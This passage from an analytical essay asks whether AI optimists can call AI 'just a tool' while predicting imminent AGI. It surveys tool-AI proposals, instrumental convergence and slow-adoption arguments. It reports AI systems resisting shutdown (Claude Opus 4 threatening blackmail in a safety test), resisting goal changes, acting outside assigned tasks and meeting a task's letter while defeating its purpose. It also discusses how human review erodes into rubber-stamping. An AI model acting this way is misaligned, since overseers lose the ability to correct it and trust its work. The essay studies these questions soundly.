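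Near the end of the March conversation, Fridman called AI an "incredible tool" that makes people more powerful, and Huang answered, "That's exactly right." Five months earlier, in October, Huang had said that AI is not a tool. The two statements conflict in wording, but they use "tool" in different senses. In October it meant something that a person operates, while in March it meant anything that adds to what people can do. A chauffeur would be a tool only in the March sense. Only the October sense would reassure someone who fears that AI will act on its own, and Huang had said that AI is not a tool in that sense.

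In the same interview, Huang said it was reasonable to expect the end of disease and thought that scientists would understand the "biological machine" in about five years. He also gave a reason for thinking that people will stay in charge of very capable machines. He said he directs about sixty colleagues who know far more than he does in their own fields. This shows that a less expert person can lead more expert ones, but those colleagues, unlike software, have salaries, contracts and reputations to lose.

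### Cars, aeroplanes and radiologists

Huang made his fullest case against the doomers in May 2026, in a conversation with the television journalist Becky Quick recorded in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). He said that AI is "not alive", has no consciousness and consists of "computers and software". He compared making AI safe to making an aeroplane safe, with backup systems and many sensors. He also said that cars are safer than they were a century ago because they contain more technology.

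Quick objected that an aeroplane cannot decide to fly itself into the ground. Huang replied that chatbots had much better safeguards than two years earlier, and that companies fix each fault after users find it. He thought the best way to improve a product was to have people use it. The comparison has some force, because aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes. But it holds only while failures are small enough for society to survive and learn from, and the people Huang was answering fear a failure too large for that.

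She then said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance that AI ends human existence at 20 to 30 percent, and asked Huang whether there was no chance or Hinton's number was wrong. Huang chose neither and said that Hinton was "completely wrong that a whole bunch of smart people aren't working to prevent" it. He claimed, without giving a source, that ten times as many people work on making AI safe and reliable as on making it smarter. Even if he is right, many people can work on a problem without solving it. Huang had conceded a few minutes earlier that "there's a lot of technology yet to invent".

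Huang's comparison with cars still allows for some regulation. He told Quick that regulators should treat AI in medical scanners like other medical instruments, and that a self-driving car should have to pass a driving test. He also wanted countries to agree not to use AI against each other, as they have with chemical and nuclear weapons. When Quick asked whether AI is a weapon, he said no, because everyone in the audience needed AI and nobody needed a nuclear bomb. That shows AI has many peaceful uses, but it could also be useful as a weapon.

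When interviewers ask about a specific case of bad behaviour by an AI model, Huang tends to discuss consciousness. In a safety test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. According to Wccftech, Huang said that the model had probably learned this from a piece of text, perhaps a novel, and that it was no sign of consciousness. He may well be right on both points, but an agent with access to email could send such a threat however it came to use blackmail.

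His argument about jobs is better supported. He told both Quick and Fridman that computer scientists had expected AI to eliminate radiologists first. Software became better than people at finding abnormalities in scans, around 2019 or 2020 by his estimate, yet the number of radiologists grew. Hospitals could scan more patients, so they needed more people to diagnose and treat them. Huang argues that reading scans is only a task, while a radiologist's purpose is to help patients. He accepts that people whose whole job is a single task are likely to lose it. He also worries that false alarms do harm, and Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that it would be "hurtful" to scare graduates away from software engineering if the country needs more engineers.

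The radiologists kept their jobs because software could do only one part of the work. An AGI in the usual sense could also compare the scan with the patient's history, discuss it with the surgeon and explain the result. Patients might still want a human doctor, but Huang's explanation would no longer show that radiologists' jobs are safe. So it matters what he means when he says that AGI is here.

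### The declaration of September 2026

On Sunday 6 September 2026, Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. He did not mention the billion-dollar company this time. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted this as Huang's third such declaration. She also credited Huang with the definition he had used in March, though the transcript shows that it was Fridman's.

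Many researchers would not accept the declaration. One common definition requires AI to match the versatility of a well-educated adult. The AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into ten tests, which include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", although he found the models astounding. He had recently spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his old playlists to Spotify, but that is an earlier model, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

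Whether Huang was right about Astra does not affect whether he contradicted himself. He made an imminence claim while dismissing the dangers. In July he had told Axios that talk of the end of humanity and the prediction that AI would destroy half of American jobs were both "complete nonsense". Four days after the AGI post, he said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In October he told Fortune that AI is completely in our control.

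Huang made these statements about the same systems within about three months. They do not strictly contradict each other, because a machine could match people at most intellectual work and remain under their control. He would be contradicting himself only if he felt safe because AI cannot do what people do.

That is his reasoning about jobs. If he still meant Fridman's test in September, his announcement was much weaker than it sounded, and the example of the radiologists still applies. If he meant AGI in the usual sense, he needs a new argument for expecting people to keep their jobs. He also needs something better than cars and aeroplanes to show that AGI will stay under control, since neither can make plans. He might find such arguments, but he did not offer them in these statements.

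### Altman fits the pattern only in part

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as a tool rather than a creature. He said people have a great deal of control over how they use it, and that it is good at tasks rather than whole jobs.

Sam Altman called AI a tool in his testimony to Congress, but he did not conclude that it poses no special danger, so his testimony does not count as a claim that AI is just a tool. At the hearing he warned that the technology could go quite wrong, and he asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2015 he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

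Altman's imminence claims came later. In *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence might be possible in a few thousand days, though it could take longer. Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. The same essay says that AI will give people tools to solve hard problems. Altman does not explain how a superintelligence would remain a tool, but he does not use the word there to dismiss a danger.

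Altman made a bolder claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), writing that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the physical world in 2027. He also argued that the change would feel gradual to people living through it, because they would soon get used to each advance. That is reassuring about how the transition will feel, but it doesn't address whether anyone will be able to control the result. Altman treated that as a separate problem and called for solving alignment.

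By late 2026 Altman expected OpenAI's coming models to be more intelligent than anything else known to humanity, and his company was calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. He has said for years that AGI is imminent, usually with a warning. A critic can ask why he keeps building something he considers so dangerous. That is a serious question, but it is about whether his conduct fits his beliefs.

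### LeCun and Ng: the consistent version

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, have also told the public not to panic, partly because they think current methods are a long way from human-level AI. Huang and Altman reject that forecast.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He argues that systems trained mainly on text do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well in it, and he has said they are less intelligent than a house cat. In late 2024 he dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. A year later he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build a different kind of system that learns how the world works.

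LeCun came closer to the imminence claim in another interview in late 2024, when he said that human-level AI might be possible within five to ten years if research went well. He argues separately that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can design future machines to pursue only the objectives people give them, within built-in limits. This argument is open to dispute, but it does not depend on AI being weak, so he would not have to abandon it if his own research succeeded.

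Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, compared fear of evil AI in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He has called AI "the new electricity", a claim of abundance that also compares AI with an earlier technology. He has said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do is many decades away, and in 2025 he called AGI overhyped. These views don't conflict, because he promises great benefits from a useful technology but denies that it will soon equal people.

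The weakness of this consistent position is that it depends on a forecast, and AI systems have improved considerably since Ng and LeCun made theirs. Ng's comparison with Mars would not reassure someone who believed Huang's announcement about Astra. Huang and Ng both want the public to be less afraid, but Huang says that AGI has arrived and Ng says that it is far off. Neither contradicts himself, but they could not both be right if they used the same definition of AGI.

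The table applies the three conditions for a contradiction to each record.

| Speaker | Tool claim? | Imminence claim? | Same systems and period? | Does "tool" rule out human-level AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2025–2026 | Yes, mainly about jobs | Nearly: bots in coding, writing, medicine and law | Yes | No. He means that AI augments people | No contradiction, but "all fake" is too strong and the argument from control is weaker |
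| Huang, October 2025 to March 2026 | He denied that AI is a tool, then agreed that it is one | Only by the billion-dollar test | Yes | In October's sense, probably; in March's, no | Contradictory wording, with two meanings of "tool" |
| Huang, July to October 2026 | Yes: AI is in our control and fears are nonsense | Yes: GPT-6 Astra is AGI | Yes | No, if people can control AGI | No strict contradiction, but his arguments about jobs and safety do not cover AGI |
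| Altman, 2023–2026 | No. He called GPT-4 a tool and asked for regulation | Yes, since 2024 | No | No. He was describing GPT-4 | No contradiction; fits the pattern only in part |
| LeCun | Partly: current AI is too limited to be a threat | Not for current methods; possibly within a decade for new ones | No | Yes for current systems; he has a separate argument for later ones | Consistent |
| Ng | Yes | No | Does not arise | Yes, since he relies on AGI being far off | Consistent, but depends on his forecast |

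## Can a system more capable than people still be only a tool?

One way to reconcile the tool claim with the imminence claim is to distinguish ability from having goals. AI might come to surpass people at physics, law and strategy and still have no goals of its own, just as a pocket calculator surpasses people at long division without having any. Someone could then predict superintelligence within a few years and also believe, without contradiction, that it will remain a tool that people use.

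Whether a system more capable than people can still be only a tool depends on who chooses the actions. A **tool system** returns information and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent chooses the actions itself. Neither definition depends on ability. A robot vacuum cleaner is a weak agent, while a program that could answer any medical question but did nothing else would be a tool system, however good its answers were.

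### Objectives without wants

Andreessen's toaster comparison overlooks machines like the chess engine, which works against its opponent without being alive. The engine searches the legal moves and likely replies, scores the positions that could result and picks the move with the best prospects. If its opponent attacks its queen, it moves the queen to safety, and if the opponent blocks that square, it finds another, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that particular position.

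The engine's objective is the result that guides its choices. AI could have objectives of this kind without being alive, though the fact that it isn't alive is some reason to doubt that it will feel resentment or fear death.

The engine also shows how narrow an objective can be. It will not bribe the referee or stop its owner from closing the program, because its search covers only moves on a board. *AGI isn't just a technology*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes agency as a matter of degree and says a chess program has a limited amount. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says a system's agency depends on how strongly it pursues goals, how intelligent it is and what actions are open to it. It gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

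The same chess engine can be a tool system or an agent. It is a tool system if it displays the best move and a player decides whether to make it, and an agent if the player connects it to an online account and leaves it to play unattended. Its calculations and playing strength are the same in both cases. The idea of a superhuman tool therefore makes sense, and three well-known proposals describe how people might build one.

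### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made his proposal in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. As he understood the institute's position, advanced AI would be an agent that maximised some quantity, so researchers had to find a quantity that was safe to maximise. Karnofsky thought even a very good team would probably fail at this. He also thought the institute had overlooked an easier option, which was to build AI that worked like most software instead of like such an agent. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than he can, but it scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user pick another.

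He described the difference as two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating from existing data which action would maximise a parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and the other actions that scored well, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can make the program display the result instead of acting on it.

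Karnofsky expected this to remove the motive for deception. Neither of the tool's instructions is to change anything in the world, so misleading its user would serve no goal, though it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He thought an AGI of this kind could be extraordinarily useful, and could even help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Their plans may be too complex for the user to assess. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but a plan to reorganise a national health service might have thousands of steps. A minister who cannot assess those steps chooses the plan only formally.

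Judging by language models, Karnofsky was partly right. Execution turned out to be separable, since the same model can answer questions in a chat window or, when other software carries out the commands it writes, operate a computer. But he also expected a tool to display its reasoning transparently, and a language model has no readable table of scores to show. If a doctor asks why it recommended a drug, the model generates more text as an explanation, and that text may not match the computation behind the recommendation.

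### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which superhuman ability is spread over many systems that each perform a task. One might translate, another might design bridges, and others would develop new services on request. Together they could do anything a single superintelligence could, but none would need an objective wider than its own task.

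Machine translation is his main example. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, since people write about all of them, but its task would still be only to turn one text into another. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without a broad objective, which answers the common worry that a system that understands the whole world will want to change it.

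Drexler applies the same reasoning to a takeoff. AI can speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself, if some programs improve training methods while others design chips or test the results. If he is right, even a very rapid takeoff would not require an agent trying to become more intelligent. His model still includes agents as one kind of product among many.

Drexler also considers how a system that only gives advice can still manipulate people, a problem that the Google Maps comparison hides. Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends treatments. If the developers score it on the health of all patients, it can raise its score by becoming more persuasive, because a patient who ignores good advice counts against it. If they score it only on how patients fare when they follow the advice, becoming more persuasive does not raise its score. Drexler recommends the second kind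 of scoring, though he accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to users for bad reasons. Developers therefore have to design an adviser to be harmless, and a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has not obviously done so.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose an AI that would explain the world without acting in it. Their Scientist AI has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a drug will damage the liver, it would estimate the probability and give its reasons, and a person or another AI could question each step.

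Predictions can change the events they describe. A forecast that one candidate is certain to win might persuade the other side's voters to stay home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. Hearing a prediction about that world cannot make it come true, so the system cannot improve its score by influencing people.

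They suggest that scientists could use the system to speed up research, companies could use it to check the actions their agents propose, and AI researchers could use it to develop superintelligence more safely. They also expect it to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, whereas they think current systems tend to become less trustworthy. This expectation rests on a theoretical guarantee that holds in the limit, as computing power grows and training approaches a perfect solution. Real systems can only approximate that solution.

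Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily undo the design. A user could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and the program and the system together would be an agent. They therefore want security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards.

Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio all hold that a highly capable AI need not be an agent, which optimists need to be true to reconcile their two claims. But none of the three concludes that AI poses no special danger. Drexler warns that the AI services he proposes could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and Bengio thinks the present course could lead to human extinction. In their proposals, AI is safe because people have worked to make it safe, whereas the "just a tool" claim implies that it is safe simply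 because it is a machine.

### Why users would choose agents anyway

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The title is a joke about incentives, since the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from users. Gwern points out that people want directions only to reach their destination, and would rather get there without having to drive. Similarly, an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a share price that will last for a few microseconds.

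Speed is a large part of the argument. Suppose a company's AI system proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take about 33 hours, so the company needs just over four people working eight hours a day on nothing else. At $60 an hour, that costs about $2,000 a day.

Making the AI faster hardly helps. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If the system in the example takes ten seconds to work out each action, it spends less than three hours in total. Even an infinitely fast replacement would shorten the process by only about 8 percent, while removing the reviewers would make it thirteen times as fast. As the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing the person.

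A company could reduce the review time by having people check only the actions that are hard to reverse. If 20 of the 1,000 actions are hard to reverse, the reviews take 40 minutes. But the system then chooses the other 980 itself, and for those it is an agent. The company could also have a second AI check every action at machine speed, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. Either arrangement might be safe enough, and Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor fast-moving AI research without taking part in every step. But these are ways to supervise an agent, so safety depends on how good the supervision is, and the company can no longer reassure people that a person decides everything.

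Human review can also fail while people are still doing it. Gwern describes this in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the engines suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games. A person who cannot improve on the machine's choices adds only errors and delay. Gwern also reports signs that pressure of work was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.

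Chess is an extreme case, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the result comes quickly. In medicine and law, people disagree about the goal, somebody has to answer for mistakes, and a client may insist on a human decision. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions missing from the human games. This is good evidence for learning by trial and error, but it does not quite show that the finished system must be an agent. AlphaGo experimented only on a Go board, and its owner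 could have sold it as an adviser. Language models pose another problem for Gwern's argument, since they acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text. Gwern still saw a reason for concern in them, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents so well after that kind of training.

A tool might even recommend that it become an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same forum as Karnofsky's, describes a user who asks for the best plan that the available money, energy and influence will allow. The AI is one of the available resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge. The user can refuse, but would then have to settle for a less effective plan, and competitors may put their own AIs in charge.

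Karnofsky had anticipated that a race for power would tempt people to build agents. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release one would also ignore theories about how to make it friendly, so the sensible response was security measures to stop them. This is a somewhat persuasive answer to the institute, but it also implies that tool AI would not stay a tool without enforcement.

### Would an agent seek power?

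Being an agent does not by itself make a system dangerous, but many people fear agents because of **instrumental convergence**, the idea that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out a version of the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

A chess engine protects its queen in most games because a queen will probably help with whatever plan it has for winning, not because it has any attachment to queens. An agent trying to cure malaria and one trying to maximise advertising revenue could both use more money and more computers. Neither would reach its present goal if somebody switched it off or gave it a different one. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists the usual candidates for such shared intermediate goals: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's own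 thinking, better technology and more resources.

If the idea is correct, the claim that AI has no wants is much less reassuring. An agent might resist being shut down without fearing death, because it could not complete its task afterward. This could happen even if its makers gave it no sinister goal and no goal about survival.

The serious objection is that the inference from "useful" to "dangerous" needs much more support than it has received. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of how often language-model agents behave this way, separates two claims that people often conflate: that certain steps would help with a wide range of goals, and that rational agents are likely to take those steps by default. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading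 defences, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, establishes it.

Extra vans would help a delivery company with almost any plan, but it does not steal its rivals' vans or overthrow the government to get them. Theft is risky and costly, and the company can do its job without it. Anyone who predicts that an AI would disempower humanity has to show that the AI would want far more power than its task needs, and that taking that power would be worth the risk and effort.

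Drexler adds that many useful goals have built-in limits. A system asked to translate a contract by noon for less than a dollar gains nothing from acquiring a data centre, because the task will be over long before the data centre could help. Since intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, it is compatible with limited ones. He expects AI systems to compete for resources somewhat as companies do, but he does not think this competition amounts to a will.

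*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but he doubts that this predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goal, we often can't tell which of two options gives it more power. For example, a chemistry laboratory is more useful than a newspaper for developing a drug but less useful for winning an election.

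Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could control everything would be well placed to achieve almost any goal, so the differences between goals matter less. The delivery company would also behave differently if no police force, rival or customer could stop it. The objection to instrumental convergence is therefore less reassuring for more capable systems, and least reassuring for a superintelligence. An optimist who predicts superintelligence can still use the objection, but has to explain why the system would never have a good chance of gaining such power, or why its goals would stay limited.

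### What agents did in 2026

Companies now sell agents as workers, and Huang has based a sales pitch on the difference between a worker and a tool. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear this development. They observe in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. This agrees with Gwern's prediction and with Bengio and colleagues' observation that the leading companies were increasingly concentrating on general-purpose agents.

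*If Anyone Builds It* also makes the stronger claim that engineers cannot make AI a docile tool merely by wishing it, because training for effectiveness tends to make a system "more driven". If that is right, disconnecting an agent from the internet would not always turn it back into a tool system, because its advice might still reflect whatever its training had favoured. But "driven" can mean anything from persisting with an assigned task to pursuing a different one, and evidence of persistence is not necessarily evidence that a system will pursue a different task.

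METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence of the second. It reports that OpenAI agents under test acted outside the scope of their assigned tasks while recognising that they were doing so. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took no payment from OpenAI for the work but accepted free use of the company's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

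This finding counts heavily against the argument that AI will not work against people because it wants nothing. The agents were not alive, but they still did things that nobody had assigned to them. Even if AI has no wants, we cannot infer from this that agents will stay within their instructions.

The finding is very little evidence about minds. An agent's written reasoning can help investigators explain its choices, but words that express a purpose do not show that the agent experienced anything. The agents' actions also do not show a lasting desire for power or any hostility to people. One company's tests over a few days cannot establish how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

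Other research suggests that power-seeking, at least, is uncommon. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) gave language models the job of maintaining an organisation's computers in an isolated test environment. They looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. After correcting for errors in the automated scoring, they estimated that the rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, they also explicitly told models to seek power, and the method detected every case.

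These low rates should make readers less confident that current agents seek power whenever they get the chance. But Azarm and Wei found other, more pronounced failures. Some models satisfied the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, and some resisted changes to their goals. Bostrom lists such resistance as a convergent step, but it was not one of the five behaviours that Azarm and Wei counted as power-seeking. Their results therefore damage the theory less than the low rates alone would suggest.

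Critics of AI development also need to say what evidence would count against their view. *Institutional AI* reports a review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in existing systems and attributed this to their lack of sophistication. That explanation is plausible, but if every negative result is explained this way, no result could count against the theory that more capable systems will seek power. Defenders of the theory should say how capable a system must be before they would expect this behaviour.

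### Do the optimists want tools?

A superhuman AI could be only a tool if its developers designed it as one and its users kept it that way. Design matters because training may give a system objectives that persist even if the system can only give advice. Use matters because a few lines of software can turn an adviser into an agent. If a system meets both conditions, "AI is just a tool" and "AGI is imminent" can both be true. An agent's safety depends on how well it is trained and supervised, and being a machine does not make it safe.

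The leading optimists mostly describe agents. Huang presents AI as a worker and wants better containment, which a system that only answers questions would not need. Andreessen says AI augments people, which fits a tool better, but the programmer he described to Rogan supervises thousands of agents. LeCun comes closest to an argument based on how AI is designed, but his obedient machines would still be agents.

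Optimists could adopt the tool proposals and argue that companies should build systems like Bengio's. They would keep much of the abundance they hope for, since an AI that only answers questions could still help scientists find drugs and engineers design power stations. They would give up some speed, and judging by the 33 hours of daily review, the loss would be severe in some businesses. Huang's case that AI can address the whole world economy would also be weaker, because it assumes that AI does the work itself.

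They would also need a way to stop other people from turning tools into agents. Bengio and colleagues look partly to the law for this, and Karnofsky looked to security measures. Andreessen claims that only a totalitarian world government could keep people from obtaining AI. If he is right, nobody can guarantee that a superhuman tool will stay a tool, so he cannot argue that it is safe because it will remain one.

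## Can AI be an ordinary technology and still bring abundance soon?

Another way to reconcile the two claims is to accept that AI is becoming very capable but argue that society will absorb it slowly, as it absorbed electricity. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but factories gained little from them for about forty years. Many owners simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. If AI spreads at that pace, AGI could arrive within a few years without making everyday life unrecognisable, and AI would still be comparable to earlier machines.

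The same delay would apply to the benefits, however. An optimist who says AI will change the world no faster than electricity did can't also promise that it will make most goods nearly free within a few years.

### The "normal technology" thesis

The best-known argument that society will absorb AI slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform mental work as earlier machines transformed physical work, but over decades.

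Neither man is a techno-optimist in the sense used here. They became known for exposing dubious and harmful uses of AI, they take its risks seriously, and they want regulation to help keep people in control.

They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. Narayanan took his examples from programming in a slide presentation of the same name:

1. **Methods.** Researchers invent a technique that gives AI a new ability. Large language models, for example, can write code.
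2. **Applications.** Companies turn the ability into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Adoption.** People start using the product, and some make simple apps for themselves.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and habits change to take advantage of it. Software might become extremely personalised, for instance.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that can do a task is often too unreliable to sell as a product for it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, repeats their example of the company Epic's hospital software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

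Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day.

Adaptation is often the slowest stage, because many people have to agree to change something together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

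The early stages also depend on the later ones, since developers learn from how people use a product. A chess program can skip this, and AlphaZero became better than any human player after about three hours of playing against itself. But a self-driving car has to learn on real roads, where mistakes can injure people. When Second Thoughts discussed the essay, the self-driving company Waymo still wasn't offering rides on freeways or in snow, though its development went back twenty years.

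This account rejects the claim that AGI is imminent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also deny that AGI would be a milestone, because they don't think reaching any level of ability would have sudden effects on society. They predict that trained teams of people will remain about as good as AI at forecasting elections and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think extra intelligence wouldn't help forecast elections because much of the outcome is random.

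*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum, argues that events have refuted both predictions or soon will. The prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to harm themselves, so talking someone into a donation or a new opinion would not refute it. But an optimist who accepts the thesis also accepts these predictions, which hold only if AI keeps failing at both tasks.

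### Resilience, and what the thesis does not say

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it, so they worry less about how quickly models improve than about how people use them. Their main policy for catastrophic risk is resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that nobody can predict in detail. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is more resilient to a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carries it out.

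Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in a few hands. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a small number of systems. Up to this point they agree with Andreessen, who also doubts that governments can contain "math and code". But he concluded that existing laws and defensive uses of AI would be enough, while they expect both benefits and safety to require hard work by institutions.

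They also expect engineers will be able to control AI without first giving it the right goals. The methods include testing before release, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it reaches set limits, and giving each system only the abilities its job requires. The guide says such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The guide also corrects two misreadings. Some readers became more sympathetic to the thesis when GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never predicted a halt in AI's progress. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly, so a much better model wouldn't refute their thesis. Other readers thought "normal" meant predictable, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society in ways few people foresee, as cars and social media did.

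The economic half of the thesis is separate from the safety half. Someone can agree that businesses will take decades to absorb AI and still doubt that it will be easy to control.

### Cowen: AGI already, growth only slightly faster

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, comes closer to combining both claims. He thinks AGI already exists by the term's original definition, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a summary of a July 2025 interview. Yet he expects AI to raise economic growth only modestly.

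In *The economic impact of AI*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. He later settled on half a point, which he calls "very much a guess" in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He says there that the estimate doesn't depend on pessimism about AI's abilities.

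The summary of the July 2025 interview gives Cowen's figure as half a point per quarter, or about two points a year. This is probably a slip, since Cowen's own text gives the figure as "a year", and so does TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of another interview six months later.

He reasons that intelligence is only one of the things an economy needs. He told The Economist, and repeated in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, that as AI improves, other shortages limit output more. If a laboratory can design a hundred promising drugs a week but can recruit patients to test only two, designing a thousand won't produce more medicines. In the January 2026 interview he said that roughly half the American economy resists this kind of change, naming government, nonprofit organisations, higher education and health care.

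He also offers some historical evidence that more artificial intelligence might not bring faster growth. The world has far more potential inventors than it had in the 1960s, yet the American economy grew faster then. The comparison is suggestive, but a company can copy a program in minutes, while a person takes twenty years to educate.

Some people can suffer sudden losses even when average growth is slow. Cowen described a country singer who earned money by recording vocals for songwriters. The singer's income fell to zero in 2025, when the songwriters switched to AI samples.

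Cowen says neither the destructive nor the utopian extreme is likely, and in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* he endorsed Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff. He can consistently say AGI is here and expect an ordinary economy because his claim about abundance is modest. In his example, an income of $80,000 grows over fifty years, into the 2070s, to almost $215,000 at 2 percent a year and almost $275,000 at 2.5 percent. The extra $60,000 is a large gain, but it takes the full fifty years to accumulate.

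### How much abundance each growth rate allows

Output per hour of work is the usual measure of an economy's productivity, and so of how much abundance it can produce. The table is calculated from compound growth and does not come from any forecaster.

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Gain after five years | Years to double | Years to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, a slow baseline | 8% | 47 | 155 |
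| 2%, the baseline plus half a point | 10% | 35 | 116 |
| 4.5%, the baseline tripled | 25% | 16 | 52 |
| 30%, explosive growth | 271% | 2.6 | 9 |

American output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that average income per person has stayed close to a path of 2 percent annual growth since 1870.

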